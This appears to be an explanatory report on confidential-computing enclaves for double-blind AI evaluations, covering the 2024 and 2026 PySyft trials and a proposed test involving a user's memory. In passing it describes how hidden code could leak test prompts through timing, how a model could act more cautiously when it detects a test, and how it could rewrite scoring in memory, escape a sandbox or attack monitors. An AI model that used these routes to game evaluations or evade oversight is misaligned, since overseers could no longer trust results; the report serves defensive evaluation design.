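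A combined report applies only to the moment when the software collected the evidence. *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (2026), a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, covers Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. It requires the operator to prevent anyone from attaching another GPU afterwards, because the existing report would not cover the new one. The draft also assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data over NVLink, but they must do so when one model is spread across eight of them. A large joint test would therefore need a format that also covers the links between GPUs.

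### What a matching hash proves

A measurement proves that the enclave loaded a particular set of files, but not that those files are harmless. If the agreed program secretly sent the auditor's questions to the developer, an enclave running it would still pass every check described so far.

Reproducible builds let anyone check which source code a hash corresponds to. Anyone who compiles the published source gets a bit-for-bit identical file, and therefore the same measurement. The auditor could read the source, compile it and compare the result with the report. The woman with the notes is unlikely to do this, but she could rely on a consumer group or a security researcher. Trask and colleagues note that a single rebuilder who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substituted program. Somebody also has to read the source carefully, because rebuilding it would not reveal a backdoor in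 the published code.

Few large projects have achieved reproducible builds, because compilers and packaging tools tend to insert timestamps, folder names and other details that vary between machines. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) reports that Debian, a widely used version of Linux, took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible image. Digital signatures inside an image are a particular obstacle because secure signing usually needs fresh random numbers. They kept outsiders from reproducing the operating system in Google DeepMind's trial. Private AI clouds have the same shortcoming. According to *OpenPcc*, Apple publishes the software images its service runs but not everything needed to rebuild them, and Google publishes neither source nor images for its Private AI Compute.

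Hugenroth and colleagues suggest compiling the software inside an enclave instead. The enclave records a hash of the source before any build instructions run, compiles the source in a sandbox (a closed-off area within the enclave) and signs a statement linking it to the compiled program. In their default set-up, this added 42 seconds at the start and made builds about 14% longer. Anyone relying on the statement has to trust the chip maker, but not whoever ran the compiler.

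Even if the published version is harmless, the developer could give one user a different version and show her a matching hash. A transparency log makes this hard to hide. The log is a public list of software hashes, and its operator can add entries but not change or delete old ones. The entries are arranged in a Merkle tree, in which neighbouring hashes are hashed together in pairs, level by level, until a single top hash represents the whole log. To prove that an entry is in a log of a million, the operator supplies only about twenty hashes, from which anyone can recompute the top hash. A second proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's. The operator could still show different logs to different people, so independent witnesses compare the top hashes. If the user's phone accepts only logged software, nobody can prepare a special version for her without leaving a public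 record.

Outsiders cannot rebuild every layer, even with good tools and a willing publisher.

| Layer | Can outsiders rebuild it from source? | Whom the parties have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Processor microcode and security-processor firmware | No | Intel or AMD |
| GPU firmware | No | NVIDIA |
| CUDA runtime and its main driver | No | NVIDIA |
| Operating system and shared test program | Yes, if the source is public and the build is reproducible | The people who review and rebuild it |
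| Secret inference and grading code | No, only its owner can | The owner, unless something restricts what the code can do |

Trask and colleagues accept the first row as unavoidable. Microcode is the processor's low-level code, and the company that makes it also signs the attestation, so the parties have to trust that company anyway. They add that every customer gets the same microcode, which makes it poorly suited to targeting one victim, and that the chip cannot misreport its microcode version. The same reasoning largely applies to GPU firmware. The closed-source parts of CUDA are an exception to Trask and colleagues' statement that every layer above the processor's firmware comes from public source. The parties can agree on a version of those files and check its hash, but they have to trust NVIDIA about what the files do.

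### When the code is secret too

The developer may want to hide inference code that reveals how its model works, and the auditor may want to hide grading code that reveals what counts as a failure. In Trask and colleagues' solution, the owner blacks out the sensitive passages, and a tool called syft-restrict checks that those passages call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. This works because secret programs consist of ordinary steps. Inference code written with PyTorch, a public library for neural networks, is a long series of additions, multiplications and other operations whose source anyone can read. The other party reads the remaining code and the tool's confirmation, then decides whether to approve the code.

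This would stop hidden code from sending the auditor's questions over the network, provided the list and the checking tool have no gaps. Gaps are hard to rule out in Python, which most of this code is written in, because a program can look up functions by name while it runs and some library functions load and run further code. *safepyrun* (Howard, 2026) describes another allow-list tool for Python as running code "safely(ish)". That tool adds a second layer that blocks network access, new processes and most file writes unless they happen inside a function the user has explicitly trusted. A joint test needs a second layer too. The simplest would be a sandbox with no network connection, so that a mistake in the list alone would not expose the questions.

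Hidden code can also leak information without using the network. A developer that is also the host can see when the enclave is busy. Using only functions on the approved list, the hidden inference code could reveal a test question by doing needless multiplication whenever the next bit was 1 and skipping it whenever the bit was 0. Even at one bit a second, a day of testing would leak 86,400 bits, or about 10,800 characters of text. Giving each answer a fixed time slot would close most of this channel but slow the test down. If the developer also receives the results, the code could hide information in them.

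An allow-list also cannot stop hidden code from behaving differently under test. Inference code needs only permitted arithmetic to compare a prompt with a stored pattern and choose a more cautious answer when they match, much as Volkswagen's cars recognised an emissions test. A developer could train the same behaviour into the weights, so publishing the code would not rule it out. But an auditor who accepts hidden code gives a dishonest developer a second place to put it.

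Some models cannot meet the rule. Google DeepMind could not express all of its inference code in approved functions for the trial, and the evaluator went ahead anyway. User memory would make the problem worse, because the code that selects notes for each prompt has to read them and may also be secret.

Hugenroth and colleagues' method could replace the blacked-out passages. It works on closed-source code, and they suggest that the enclave could also certify the results of automatic code checks. The developer would submit its full inference code to an enclave running a checking program that all the parties had read. The others would learn only whether the code passed and the hash of the compiled file, which they could add to their expected values. Hugenroth and colleagues tested their system on open-source software, including a compiler and the Linux kernel, so nobody knows yet how well it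 would handle a frontier developer's code. Automatic checkers also miss problems their designers did not foresee, so the parties would still need the sandbox.

### What can change after launch

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) defines attestation as a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch. Hugenroth and colleagues warn that on enclaves such as SEV-SNP, attestation guarantees only what was loaded at launch, not what runs later. Trask and colleagues give the example of an operating system that allows remote logins, which would let an administrator change the code after the parties have checked its hash. They therefore remove remote login from the enclave's software.

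Schambach and colleagues found the same weakness in Kubernetes, software that many cloud companies use to manage customers' programs. An administrator can use an ordinary Kubernetes command to enter a confidential virtual machine with full privileges. Their system therefore adds a second measurement at runtime. A module in the operating system's kernel, which the hardware has already measured at startup, hashes the AI application while it is running and signs the result. A key service checks this measurement and gives the decryption keys to the application instead of the whole virtual machine. The module also disables memory dumps, so an administrator who gets in cannot use one to copy the keys.

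Repeating the launch report does not prove that a program is unchanged since startup. Manifold's machines send a new report about every 72 minutes, and the broker compares its measurements with the values expected at startup. Each report includes a fresh nonce, which proves that the signature is recent but not that the measurements are. If someone altered a program in memory after startup, the next report could contain the same measurements under a new signature.

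Trask and colleagues overlook this difference when they speculate about testing very capable models. They suggest that if a model tried to change its weights, its sandbox or its harness (the software that gives it tasks and records its answers), the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would halt immediately. A launch measurement would not detect the change. If the model found a flaw that let it rewrite the scoring function in memory, the hash taken when the harness loaded would stay the same, and the next report would still match. A mismatch alone would not stop the machine either. A key broker could refuse to release the next key, but the enclave would already have the keys it needed for the test.

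To get closer to what Trask and colleagues have in mind, engineers could confine the model, and any code it writes, to a sandbox and run a monitoring program outside it. The monitor would hash the harness and weights before the test, at intervals during it, and before releasing the results, and would shut down the virtual machine if either had changed. Hugenroth and colleagues similarly protect their source code with a program outside the sandbox that accepts the source hash before the build starts and rejects any later replacement, so the build cannot change the recorded hash.

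Such a monitor can check only things that should stay the same, which excludes the conversation, any notes the assistant updates, and weights that are being fine-tuned. It could also miss a change that the model made and reversed between two checks, and a model that escaped the sandbox could attack the monitor. A read-only harness and a sandbox that is hard to escape would therefore protect the test more than the hashes would, though the hashes would give the auditor some evidence that both protections had worked.

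## What have developers and auditors tried so far?

Developers and auditors have tried this kind of test together at least three times, once in 2024 with public stand-ins and twice in 2026 with a commercial model. Each time they used PySyft, open-source software from the US nonprofit OpenMined for running programs on data that its owner keeps hidden. None of the trials included a user's memory, but they show how two organisations with secrets from each other can agree on a test, and how much they still have to take on trust.

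### A rehearsal with public data

In the 2024 pilot, OpenMined worked with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), a government body that tests AI models. According to Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI had published in 2019, instead of one of its own models. The institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, instead of its confidential questions, so neither risked exposing a secret. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, on an AMD processor with SEV-SNP and an NVIDIA H100 whose confidential mode was still in public beta. Andrew Trask of OpenMined led both *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* and the 2026 report, *Double Blind Evals*.

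Anthropic and the institute each set up a PySyft server, called a Datasite, on their own machines. Each Datasite held the real model or questions and also a mock version, which had the same format but made-up content. The test then went through five steps:

1. A researcher studied the mocks and wrote the test code against them.
2. The researcher submitted the code with policies on what could go into the enclave, how the code could run and what could come out.
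3. Anthropic and the institute each reviewed the code and the policies, could check the enclave's attestation for themselves, and signed their approval.
4. The Datasites sent the real model and the real questions to the enclave over encrypted channels.
5. The enclave ran the code, sent the results to the researcher and shut down, deleting whatever was left.

A shared log recorded every action, so either side could check what the other had done. Mocks would also be useful in a joint test, because an auditor could write and debug the whole comparison on invented notes, and the woman's real notes would enter the enclave only for the final run.

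Trask and colleagues (2024) report that, with everyone on one call, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, computing the answers and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of this. They also wanted to judge the approach by how long each organisation needed to get permission to take part, but they give no figure.

The mocks revealed the model's full architecture to the outside researcher. This was harmless with GPT-2, but a developer would not accept it for a closed model. The team hoped to solve this with deferred execution, in which a researcher writes instructions for a model without seeing its internal design and the enclave carries them out later. In 2026 Trask and colleagues still listed this as future work.

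Participants also complained about the amount of technical detail. Several wanted something like the padlock in a web browser, which indicates that a connection is secure without showing the certificates behind it.

Developers in medicine have come closer to running such tests with personal data. Trask and colleagues mention MedPerf, a platform that tests medical AI on private data without the data leaving the institution that holds it. MedPerf's developers have since evaluated encrypted medical-imaging models in one of Google's enclaves. But in a medical benchmark the patients' data are the test questions, so there are still only two secrets to protect, the model and the data.

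### Two evaluations of Gemini

In the 2026 trials, both sides had real secrets. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google had released a year earlier as the fastest and cheapest model in its 2.5 family.

The first evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent audits. Its founder, Miles Brundage, led policy research at OpenAI. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch, some from employees of leading AI companies. AVERI refuses cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models, including Google DeepMind's. Brundage said AVERI took no payment for this trial, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

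The questions came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark made by the industry group MLCommons. MLCommons holds back a reserve of prompts that no model has ever processed, so that it can replace older ones as they leak. The prompts in the trial covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The suppliers who wrote them had signed non-disclosure agreements, and MLCommons did not circulate the prompts widely even among its own working groups. (Trask and colleagues call the benchmark version 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another.)

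Google ran Flash-Lite on a Google Cloud machine with Intel TDX and a single H100. The model fit on one GPU, so Google avoided the unencrypted links between GPUs in Hopper's eight-GPU mode. Google's model server took requests through Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine without using a network.

The approval process resembled the one from 2024, with a few changes. Each side could now redact parts of its code, subject to the allow-list check. The evaluator no longer needed a mock model, because most language models accept requests in a standard form. The two sides also agreed in advance who would receive the results. Either side could launch the enclave, and the only extra power the launcher gained was the ability to shut it down.

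AVERI encrypted the prompts before sending them, and only AVERI could decrypt the answers, which its staff then graded. It gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and a few numbers. Google learned something about its model's performance but, by this account, saw none of the questions or answers.

In the general design, the enclave grades the answers and sends the evaluator only summary figures. AVERI's staff instead read and graded the answers themselves. This exposed nobody in the trial, because the answers contained no private information. In a joint test, an answer could mention the woman's depression or her debts, and a human grader would read what the enclave was supposed to hide. Because people did the grading, the trial also left the design's protection for secret grading code largely untested.

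Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the second evaluation, using its own private prompts to test whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore's context. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that Google could not see these prompts or the responses either. Trask and colleagues give almost no other details about this run and do not say who graded the answers.

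None of the organisations has published scores, the number of prompts or the time taken for either evaluation. They may have had good reasons, as they were testing a method rather than judging Gemini. But outsiders cannot tell whether the model behaved normally inside the enclave. Google and AVERI could have checked this without revealing secrets by sending the same public prompts to the model in the enclave and through the ordinary API, then publishing both scores.

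An audit required by law would have to report more. From 2028, an Illinois statute will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits and publish summaries of them. MINT Research also reports that Carly Tryens, who wrote AVERI's account of the trial, complains that such rules require security and privacy but give little guidance on how to achieve them. She wants policymakers to be ambitious in requiring deep access, and sees the enclave as a middle option between sharing everything and sharing nothing.

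### What "double-blind" means when Google runs the machine

In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) use "double-blind" to mean that the evaluator cannot see the model's weights and Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. In a medical trial, the term means that neither the patients nor the doctors know who is getting the drug, so their expectations cannot influence the result. AVERI's graders were not blind in this medical sense, because they knew whose model they were grading.

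A memory test could also blind its graders, as in medical trials. The enclave could shuffle the answers given with and without the woman's notes, so that graders would not know which were which unless an answer referred to the notes.

One half of Isaac and colleagues' claim is better supported than the other. AVERI received only the model's outputs, so there is little reason to doubt that it never saw the weights. The weights also stayed in Google's own cloud, so the trials do not show whether a developer would agree to the harder request of sending a closed model to an enclave on somebody else's machine.

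AVERI had to rely on Google in several ways, as a comparison with the earlier pilot shows.

| Role | 2024 pilot | 2026 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied the model | Anthropic | Google |
| Supplied the questions | UK AI Safety Institute | MLCommons, then Singapore's AI Safety Institute |
| Ran the cloud | Microsoft | Google |
| Verified the attestation | Microsoft and NVIDIA | Google |
| Made the processor | AMD | Intel |
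| Made the GPU | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |

In 2024, Microsoft helped verify an enclave on its own cloud. This was a weakness, though Microsoft was neither the developer nor the auditor. The weakness was greater in 2026, when Google owned the model under test, ran the machine and told the evaluators that the machine was sound.

In the design Trask and colleagues proposed, every participant checks the hardware's report independently, so Google would not have had the last of these roles. In the trials, however, they relied on Google's service to sign and verify the report, which they acknowledge required more trust in Google. They also argue that a cloud host and a chip maker would have to collude to break the protection, but this is true only if someone other than the host checks the report. If AVERI had only Google's verdict to go on, Google could in principle have vouched for a machine with no working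 protection, without Intel's help.

AVERI could not fully check the software either. Google's inference code had to handle the prompts in readable form, and Trask and colleagues concede that nobody could inspect or allow-list all of that code. Rewriting Gemini to use only public libraries would have taken too much engineering work for the project. Trask and colleagues told AVERI about this gap, and AVERI accepted it. They describe no separate barrier that would have stopped the uninspected code from using the network, though a model server that communicates through local sockets would not need one.

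The operating system also came from Google. Its source code and expected hashes are public, and outsiders have validated its build process, but they can't reproduce the operating system because each build uses private signing keys.

Each of these gaps might be tolerable alone. For example, an auditor who cannot read all the inference code could rely on an operating system that blocks network access, and use attestation to confirm that this system was running. But in the trials, Google supplied the code, the operating system and the attestation, so these safeguards were not independent of one another.

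Nothing suggests that Google looked at the prompts. Doing so would have required deliberate deception, probably by several employees, and would have been very embarrassing if discovered. I would read "double-blind" here to mean that the enclave protects strongly against the more common danger, an accidental leak into training data, but much less against a dishonest developer.

An auditor may accept this for a benchmark like AILuminate, where leaked prompts can be replaced with new ones. It is less satisfactory for the uses Isaac and colleagues consider most important, such as cybersecurity tests and evaluations by governments, because a government might not want to trust a foreign company with its questions. The woman with the notes would have even less reason to accept it, because her medical history can't be replaced if it leaks.

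AVERI or another outsider could improve the set-up most directly by running the verification service or checking the Intel and NVIDIA signatures itself. Moving the test to another company's cloud would also separate the roles, but Google would then have to trust a competitor with its weights. Independent scrutiny would also help. *Double Blind Evals* has thirty authors, and half of them, including Trask, list Google as an affiliation. MINT Research pointed out the same limits from outside but worked from the published accounts, and no independent team seems to have attacked or audited the set-up.

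### Is agreement now the bottleneck?

Trask and colleagues conclude that computing overhead no longer limits such tests, and that the main obstacle is now the human work of legal agreements and code review. They cite NVIDIA's figure of less than 5% for the overhead and did not measure it in the trials. Their evidence for the human obstacle is the 2024 pilot, where people's time made up about 96% of the total.

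That percentage is weak evidence because the computing and the discussion were both unrealistically short. A GPU needs very little time to run a model as small as GPT-2 on a five-row dataset. Answering ten thousand questions one after another, at two seconds each, would take about five and a half hours. The 27 minutes of discussion were also atypical. The model and the data were public, so approving bad code posed no risk to either organisation, and the lawyers had nothing to protect. The 2026 trials could have supplied realistic figures, but nobody published how long the contracts, the reviews or the computing took. OpenMined does thank Google's security, legal and engineering staff, which indicates who was involved.

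Private AI clouds provide better evidence about code review. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's Private AI Compute between April and September, with ten consultants involved. The review excluded the underlying confidential computing platform, which users also have to trust. A joint test would involve a smaller program than a commercial service, but nobody could review it properly during a half-hour call.

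Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them high severity, in the enclave service behind WhatsApp's AI features. One was that the system loaded configuration files after taking its measurement. A malicious employee at Meta, which owns WhatsApp, could have added a line to those files that made the enclave load hostile code, and the attestation would still have matched. An auditor who skipped a review like this one could have sent secrets to that enclave with every check passing.

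For this reason I think "procedural overhead" is a poor description of code review. Trask and colleagues hope that standard tools will eventually reduce the human effort almost to zero, as the browser padlock has done for web connections. The padlock works because every website uses the same few protocols, which specialists have examined for decades. Reviewers could examine PySyft, the operating system and the sandbox once, and later tests could rely on the same hashes. But they would still have to review every new version of each developer's inference code and each auditor's grading code.

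Some of the legal and scientific negotiation is also hard to remove. *Auditor in a box*, a proposal for enclave-based audits, has both sides sign a Plan that fixes the inputs, the steps of the computation and the outputs that may leave the enclave. The enclave will run whatever is in the Plan, including a test that measures the wrong thing. Two organisations that disagree about what counts as a harmful answer therefore have to settle this before they launch anything, as they would without an enclave.

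Google also could not meet the design's own rule on hidden code in the trials because the engineering was too difficult. The same paper lists large clusters of confidential GPUs as the next milestone, since frontier models no longer fit on one H100. Trask and colleagues are probably right that the human work now takes longer than the computation for a model the size of Flash-Lite, but engineers still have to build much of the system that lawyers would be agreeing to for the largest models.

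Time spent negotiating an agreement matters most shortly before a release. Outside teams had a few days with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a month of contract talks would have taken several times that long. Computing can run unattended overnight, but a delayed signature holds up all the work. A developer and an auditor who expect to work together repeatedly could sign a standing agreement, review the shared software in advance and leave only the new model's code to review in the final days.

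The evaluator is usually in the weaker position in such talks. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between AI companies and the outsiders who assess them, with no uniform rules to fall back on. There is no sign that Google pressured AVERI, but Google decided how much of its code to rewrite, and AVERI then had to accept the remaining gap or give up the first trial of its kind. If a regulator or an industry body set a minimum standard for hidden code, the next evaluator would not face that choice.

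Including user memory would require more people to agree to the test and more computation on the GPU. The user would also have to approve the program, and she cannot be expected to read Python. If she and a thousand other volunteers used the same program, one reviewer could approve it for all of them, so each person's agreement would take less work.

The computing would not get cheaper in the same way, because each person's notes need separate runs. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that testing a whole system rather than just a model adds many sources of variation to the result. An auditor might therefore have to ask each question dozens of times, with and without the notes, before attributing a difference to memory, and that many runs could make computing the bottleneck again.

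### Plans for further tests

In March 2026 OpenMined also signed a research agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, to use PySyft for evaluations in which the data, the model or the benchmark must stay confidential. Neither side seems to have published results yet. Tinfoil (2026) describes working with Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, on enclaves for grey-box tests.

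The American project comes closest to the problem of user memory. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) gives data protection as one reason for secrecy, and explains that evaluators increasingly need real-world or sensitive data to predict how AI systems will behave in actual use. The partners might, for example, measure productivity gains and other effects on the workforce. The announcement does not mention the memories that assistants keep about their users.

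## How could a user's memory be brought into the test?

Apple, Google and Meta already process personal data in enclaves for ordinary users. When a task is too demanding for someone's phone, the phone checks the attestation of a server in the company's private AI cloud, encrypts the request so that only the enclave can read it, and sends it with whatever personal information the task needs. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, observes that an auditor verifying such a service would do much the same as the user's software does at the start of a session. An auditor who wants to test memory could therefore reuse a lot of existing engineering. But each company built its cloud to run only its own software.

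### Private AI clouds

OpenAI began testing a similar service for businesses in November 2026.

| Service | What the company promises | Memory between sessions | Could an outside auditor run a joint test in it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Neither Apple nor the host can read requests | None in the cloud | Only with Apple's approval |
| Google Private AI Compute | Google cannot read requests | None in the cloud | Only if Google added the test to its closed software |
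| Meta Private Processing | Neither Meta nor WhatsApp can read messages | None in the cloud | Only if Meta added the test to its software |
| OpenAI Private Inference | OpenAI's staff cannot read prompts or answers | Not disclosed | Not on offer |

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 on its own chips. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the service is now extending to Google's data centres, on Intel processors with TDX and NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. Google's machines run Apple's software on a user's data, which neither company should be able to see. Some of Apple's precautions would also suit a joint test. Apple keeps the attested keys in a separate confidential virtual machine that takes no outside input, so an attacker who took over the model server with a malicious prompt would not get them. For components that could leak user data, Apple also bases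 attestation on at least two independent vendors, so one vendor's mistake is not enough for an untrustworthy machine to pass.

The private clouds do not store the user's memory. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, promised that Private Cloud Compute would use data only to fulfil a request and never store it, according to Mint's *Will Google train its AI on your Siri data?*. Google and Meta also designed their services to discard a user's data after each session. Yet the new Siri can search messages, emails and photos and continue a conversation on another device, according to Business Standard's *Apple AI now runs on Google, Nvidia tech*. The memory behind those features must therefore be stored outside the private cloud, and the relevant parts must be sent with each request.

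The auditor could send the same request with the user's notes attached and then without them, and compare the results. Copying the user's memory into the enclave would be harder. Mint reports that an Apple device sends only the data relevant to the task, so software on the phone has to read the request before it can choose the data. If the phone did this during a test, the auditor's questions would pass through it in readable form. To keep the questions secret, the user would have to send her whole collection of data to the enclave, and Apple would have to supply the software that searches it.

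Apple gives security researchers access to live servers in a research mode. But its devices trust only software that Apple has approved, so a phone would not send anything to an auditor's own test program. This rule protects users from attackers who might pose as auditors to steal their data. An auditor would have to persuade Apple, one of the companies being examined, to approve the test.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic are planning

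*OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the private inference service's first pilot, with a small group of business customers, on 25 November. OpenAI says the customers' prompts and answers stay inside attested enclaves. According to IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, OpenAI had not disclosed how the service works or when it would open more widely. Anthropic called its research on confidential inference "just a sketch" and said it was too soon to forecast any features. *OpenPcc* points out that the white paper Anthropic wrote with Pattern Labs has no deployable implementation.

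Both companies have gone further with a related problem, which is how to look for misuse in conversations they have promised not to keep. Some business customers have zero data retention, meaning that OpenAI deletes their prompts and answers after processing them. Its automatic checks could then examine only one exchange at a time, and would miss an attack spread over many harmless-looking requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a remedy called Private Safety Processing. The conversations stay on the customer's own systems, or in an option still under development, on OpenAI's systems under keys that the customer controls. Automatic checks look for patterns across them and tell OpenAI only the type and severity of a problem. A customer who wants to appeal can choose to share more. (Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material are an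 exception, because the law requires OpenAI to report them.)

Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, also stores the data in cloud accounts the customer controls, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Anthropic's system was in beta by late November, while OpenAI had opened Private Safety Processing to only a few companies, as the Russian article *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026) reports.

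The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* cites a report that the system does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, so it would not cover the woman with the notes. A hospital or bank that already holds the keys to its conversations might therefore be an easier first partner for a joint test than a private person, although its records would describe patients or clients who had no part in the decision to join.

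### The auditor in a box

The auditor-in-a-box design of 2026 puts a user's private chats into an enclave and lets another party ask a few agreed questions about them. Its designers wanted developers to be able to look for misuse across many conversations without being able to read them at will. The design works as follows:

1. The customer and the developer sign a Plan, which fixes the kinds of question the developer may ask and the form of the answers.
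2. The enclave creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one with its attestation. The hardware ties the private key to that exact software on that particular chip.
3. The developer encrypts each conversation with the public key and stores only the encrypted version.
4. When the developer later submits a question, the enclave checks it against the Plan. If the question is allowed, the enclave decrypts the logs, works out the answer and releases only what the Plan permits.

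An open-weight language model inside the enclave reads the logs, and both sides can examine that model beforehand. Ordinary code controls what leaves, and it can cut the output to a single bit, a yes or a no. The limit holds for that run even if something in the logs confuses the language model, which is a good reason to put the limit in the code. (Many runs could still reveal more than one would.)

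The enclave will sometimes flag a harmless conversation, so the design includes an appeals route. The person concerned can correct an error in the data, such as a typing mistake that triggered the flag, or propose a second question. For example, if the enclave flagged a reference to a public figure, the second question might establish that the name referred to an internal product. The enclave evaluates the appeal using prompts that both sides have signed, so nobody has to hand over the conversation. A public log records accepted and rejected appeals, which would expose someone who kept resubmitting small changes until one passed. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds its privacy infrastructure, still lists appeals among the challenges of such systems, along with incidents and software updates.

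Software updates would be a particular problem for a memory that accumulates over months. A security fix changes the enclave's measurement, so the new version could not get the old private key from the hardware. Unless the old version could transfer the logs safely, the user would have to either keep using an enclave with a known flaw or lose her history.

If the model in the enclave is public, a dishonest party can also experiment with its own copy until it finds text that makes the model give the wrong answer, and then plant that text in its data. The designers suggest choosing at random among several models when the test starts, or letting each side add its own secret filter. In a joint test, the developer would be best placed to plant such text, because its own model would write the answers being graded. The auditor should therefore keep the choice of grading model secret.

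In the worked example, a user uploads a batch of her own chats to an enclave. An imaginary AI developer, OpenBrain, may ask only what percentage are about work rather than personal matters. The enclave checks the question, classifies the chats and releases the totals. The Plan forbids raw text and personal details, and sets a minimum group size of three.

The software runs in a real enclave on Tinfoil's service, but the designers admit that the demonstration is not secure. Anyone can sign in as both parties and see each side's data. A restart may erase the plans and the data, and no determined attacker has yet tried to break the protections. The demonstration shows that the steps work together, but it is not safe to use with real chats.

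### An illustration of a three-party test

The auditor-in-a-box design uses a public model to read a user's private data, while the Gemini trials used a secret model and no private data. Combining the two gives a test that fits the case of the woman with the notes. The protocol below is only an illustration, and nobody appears to have run anything like it.

1. **Agree.** The developer, the auditor and the user approve one program and one Plan, with a reviewer reading the code on the user's behalf. The auditor has already debugged the program on invented notes.
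2. **Check.** The host starts the enclave, and each party verifies its attestation independently.
3. **Release the keys.** The developer goes first, because a large model takes longest to load. The auditor follows, and the user's phone goes last, so that her notes are readable inside the enclave for the shortest time.
4. **Load the snapshot.** The program decrypts a dated copy of her notes, chats and files and makes it read-only. (Whether the copy is genuine needs its own check.)
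5. **Run the prompts.** The model answers each of the auditor's 200 prompts twice, in separate new sessions, once with her memory and once with an empty one. The model version, settings and displayed date stay the same.
6. **Grade.** A grading program marks every answer as harmful or not, without being told which answers used the memory.
7. **Compare.** The program calculates the difference and releases only the figures that the Plan allows.
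8. **Erase.** The program deletes the keys, weights, prompts, notes and answers, and shuts the enclave down.

Let xᵢ be 1 if the answer to prompt i is harmful with her memory and 0 if it is not, and let yᵢ be the same for the answer without it. The effect of her memory on these prompts is then

D = (1/200) × Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)

Suppose 30 of 200 prompts get a harmful answer both with and without her memory, 22 only with it, 6 only without it, and 142 in neither case. The harmful share is 52 of 200 (26%) with memory and 36 of 200 (18%) without, so the difference D is 8 percentage points.

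Some of those changes could be chance. With b = 22, c = 6 and n = 200, the standard error of D is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n ≈ 2.6 percentage points

which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 13 points. Using the same prompts both times makes the test more precise. If the auditor had found the same two percentages with 200 different prompts in each condition, the margin would have been about 8 points either way, and the result could just about have been due to chance.

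The interval applies to this woman and to prompts like these. One pair of answers per prompt is enough to estimate an average, but the auditor would need repeated runs to say which individual prompts her notes affect. Her notes also make the input longer, and a model may behave differently after any long text. Adding a third condition, with harmless invented notes of the same length, would help separate the effect of what her notes say from the effect of their length, but would require 600 answers instead of 400.

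The final step, shutting down the enclave, destroys the temporary key to its memory, but the host still has the encrypted files that the parties sent. Each party should therefore encrypt its files with a key made only for this test and destroy its own copy of the key afterwards.

### Why the test needs a copy

An auditor could skip the snapshot and send the 200 prompts through the woman's own account, but this could harm her. The assistant might save the auditor's questions about self-harm or weapons as facts about her and use them in later answers. The developer's misuse checks might also flag her account. The measurements would also be less reliable, because a note saved after the first prompt could change the answer to the second.

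With a snapshot, the program can restore the original memory before every prompt and delete anything the assistant tries to add. A test of whether memory makes an assistant less careful over a long conversation would need to keep those additions until the conversation ends, since they are part of what the auditor is studying. The assistant could write them to a temporary copy, which the program would then delete.

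A realistic snapshot has to include the stored notes, the search index, and the software that decides which passages to add to a prompt. If the service rewrites its summary of a user overnight, the auditor also needs the latest summary and perhaps the program that writes it. Even a complete snapshot goes out of date. One taken in March would record the woman's depression but perhaps not the money trouble that followed, so the auditor should report the snapshot's date with the result.

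Connected accounts are harder to copy. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) introduces always-on agents that each have their own computer and work across the apps a user chooses to connect. Such an agent could answer a test prompt by emailing the woman's sister or moving her money. Even a harmless lookup would be a problem, because it would send a request outside the enclave. Gloria Z describes a personal bot running in an enclave on Amazon's cloud that sends its prompts to Claude through Anthropic's ordinary interface, so Anthropic can still receive them in readable form.

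The enclave therefore needs imitation tools and no connection to the real ones. A simulated mailbox could hold copies of her messages and record outgoing mail without delivering it. Simulated banking could show her actual balance and simulate transfers. The auditor would have to make these tools realistic, because a model that detected a fake bank might behave better than usual. The tools also have to work the same way in both conditions. If her mailbox were available in only one, the auditor would measure the effect of the mailbox as well as the memory. No one can put a convincing copy of the whole web in an enclave, so a test of an agent that browses freely would be less realistic than a test of one that answers questions.

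### Secrets that belong to more than one person

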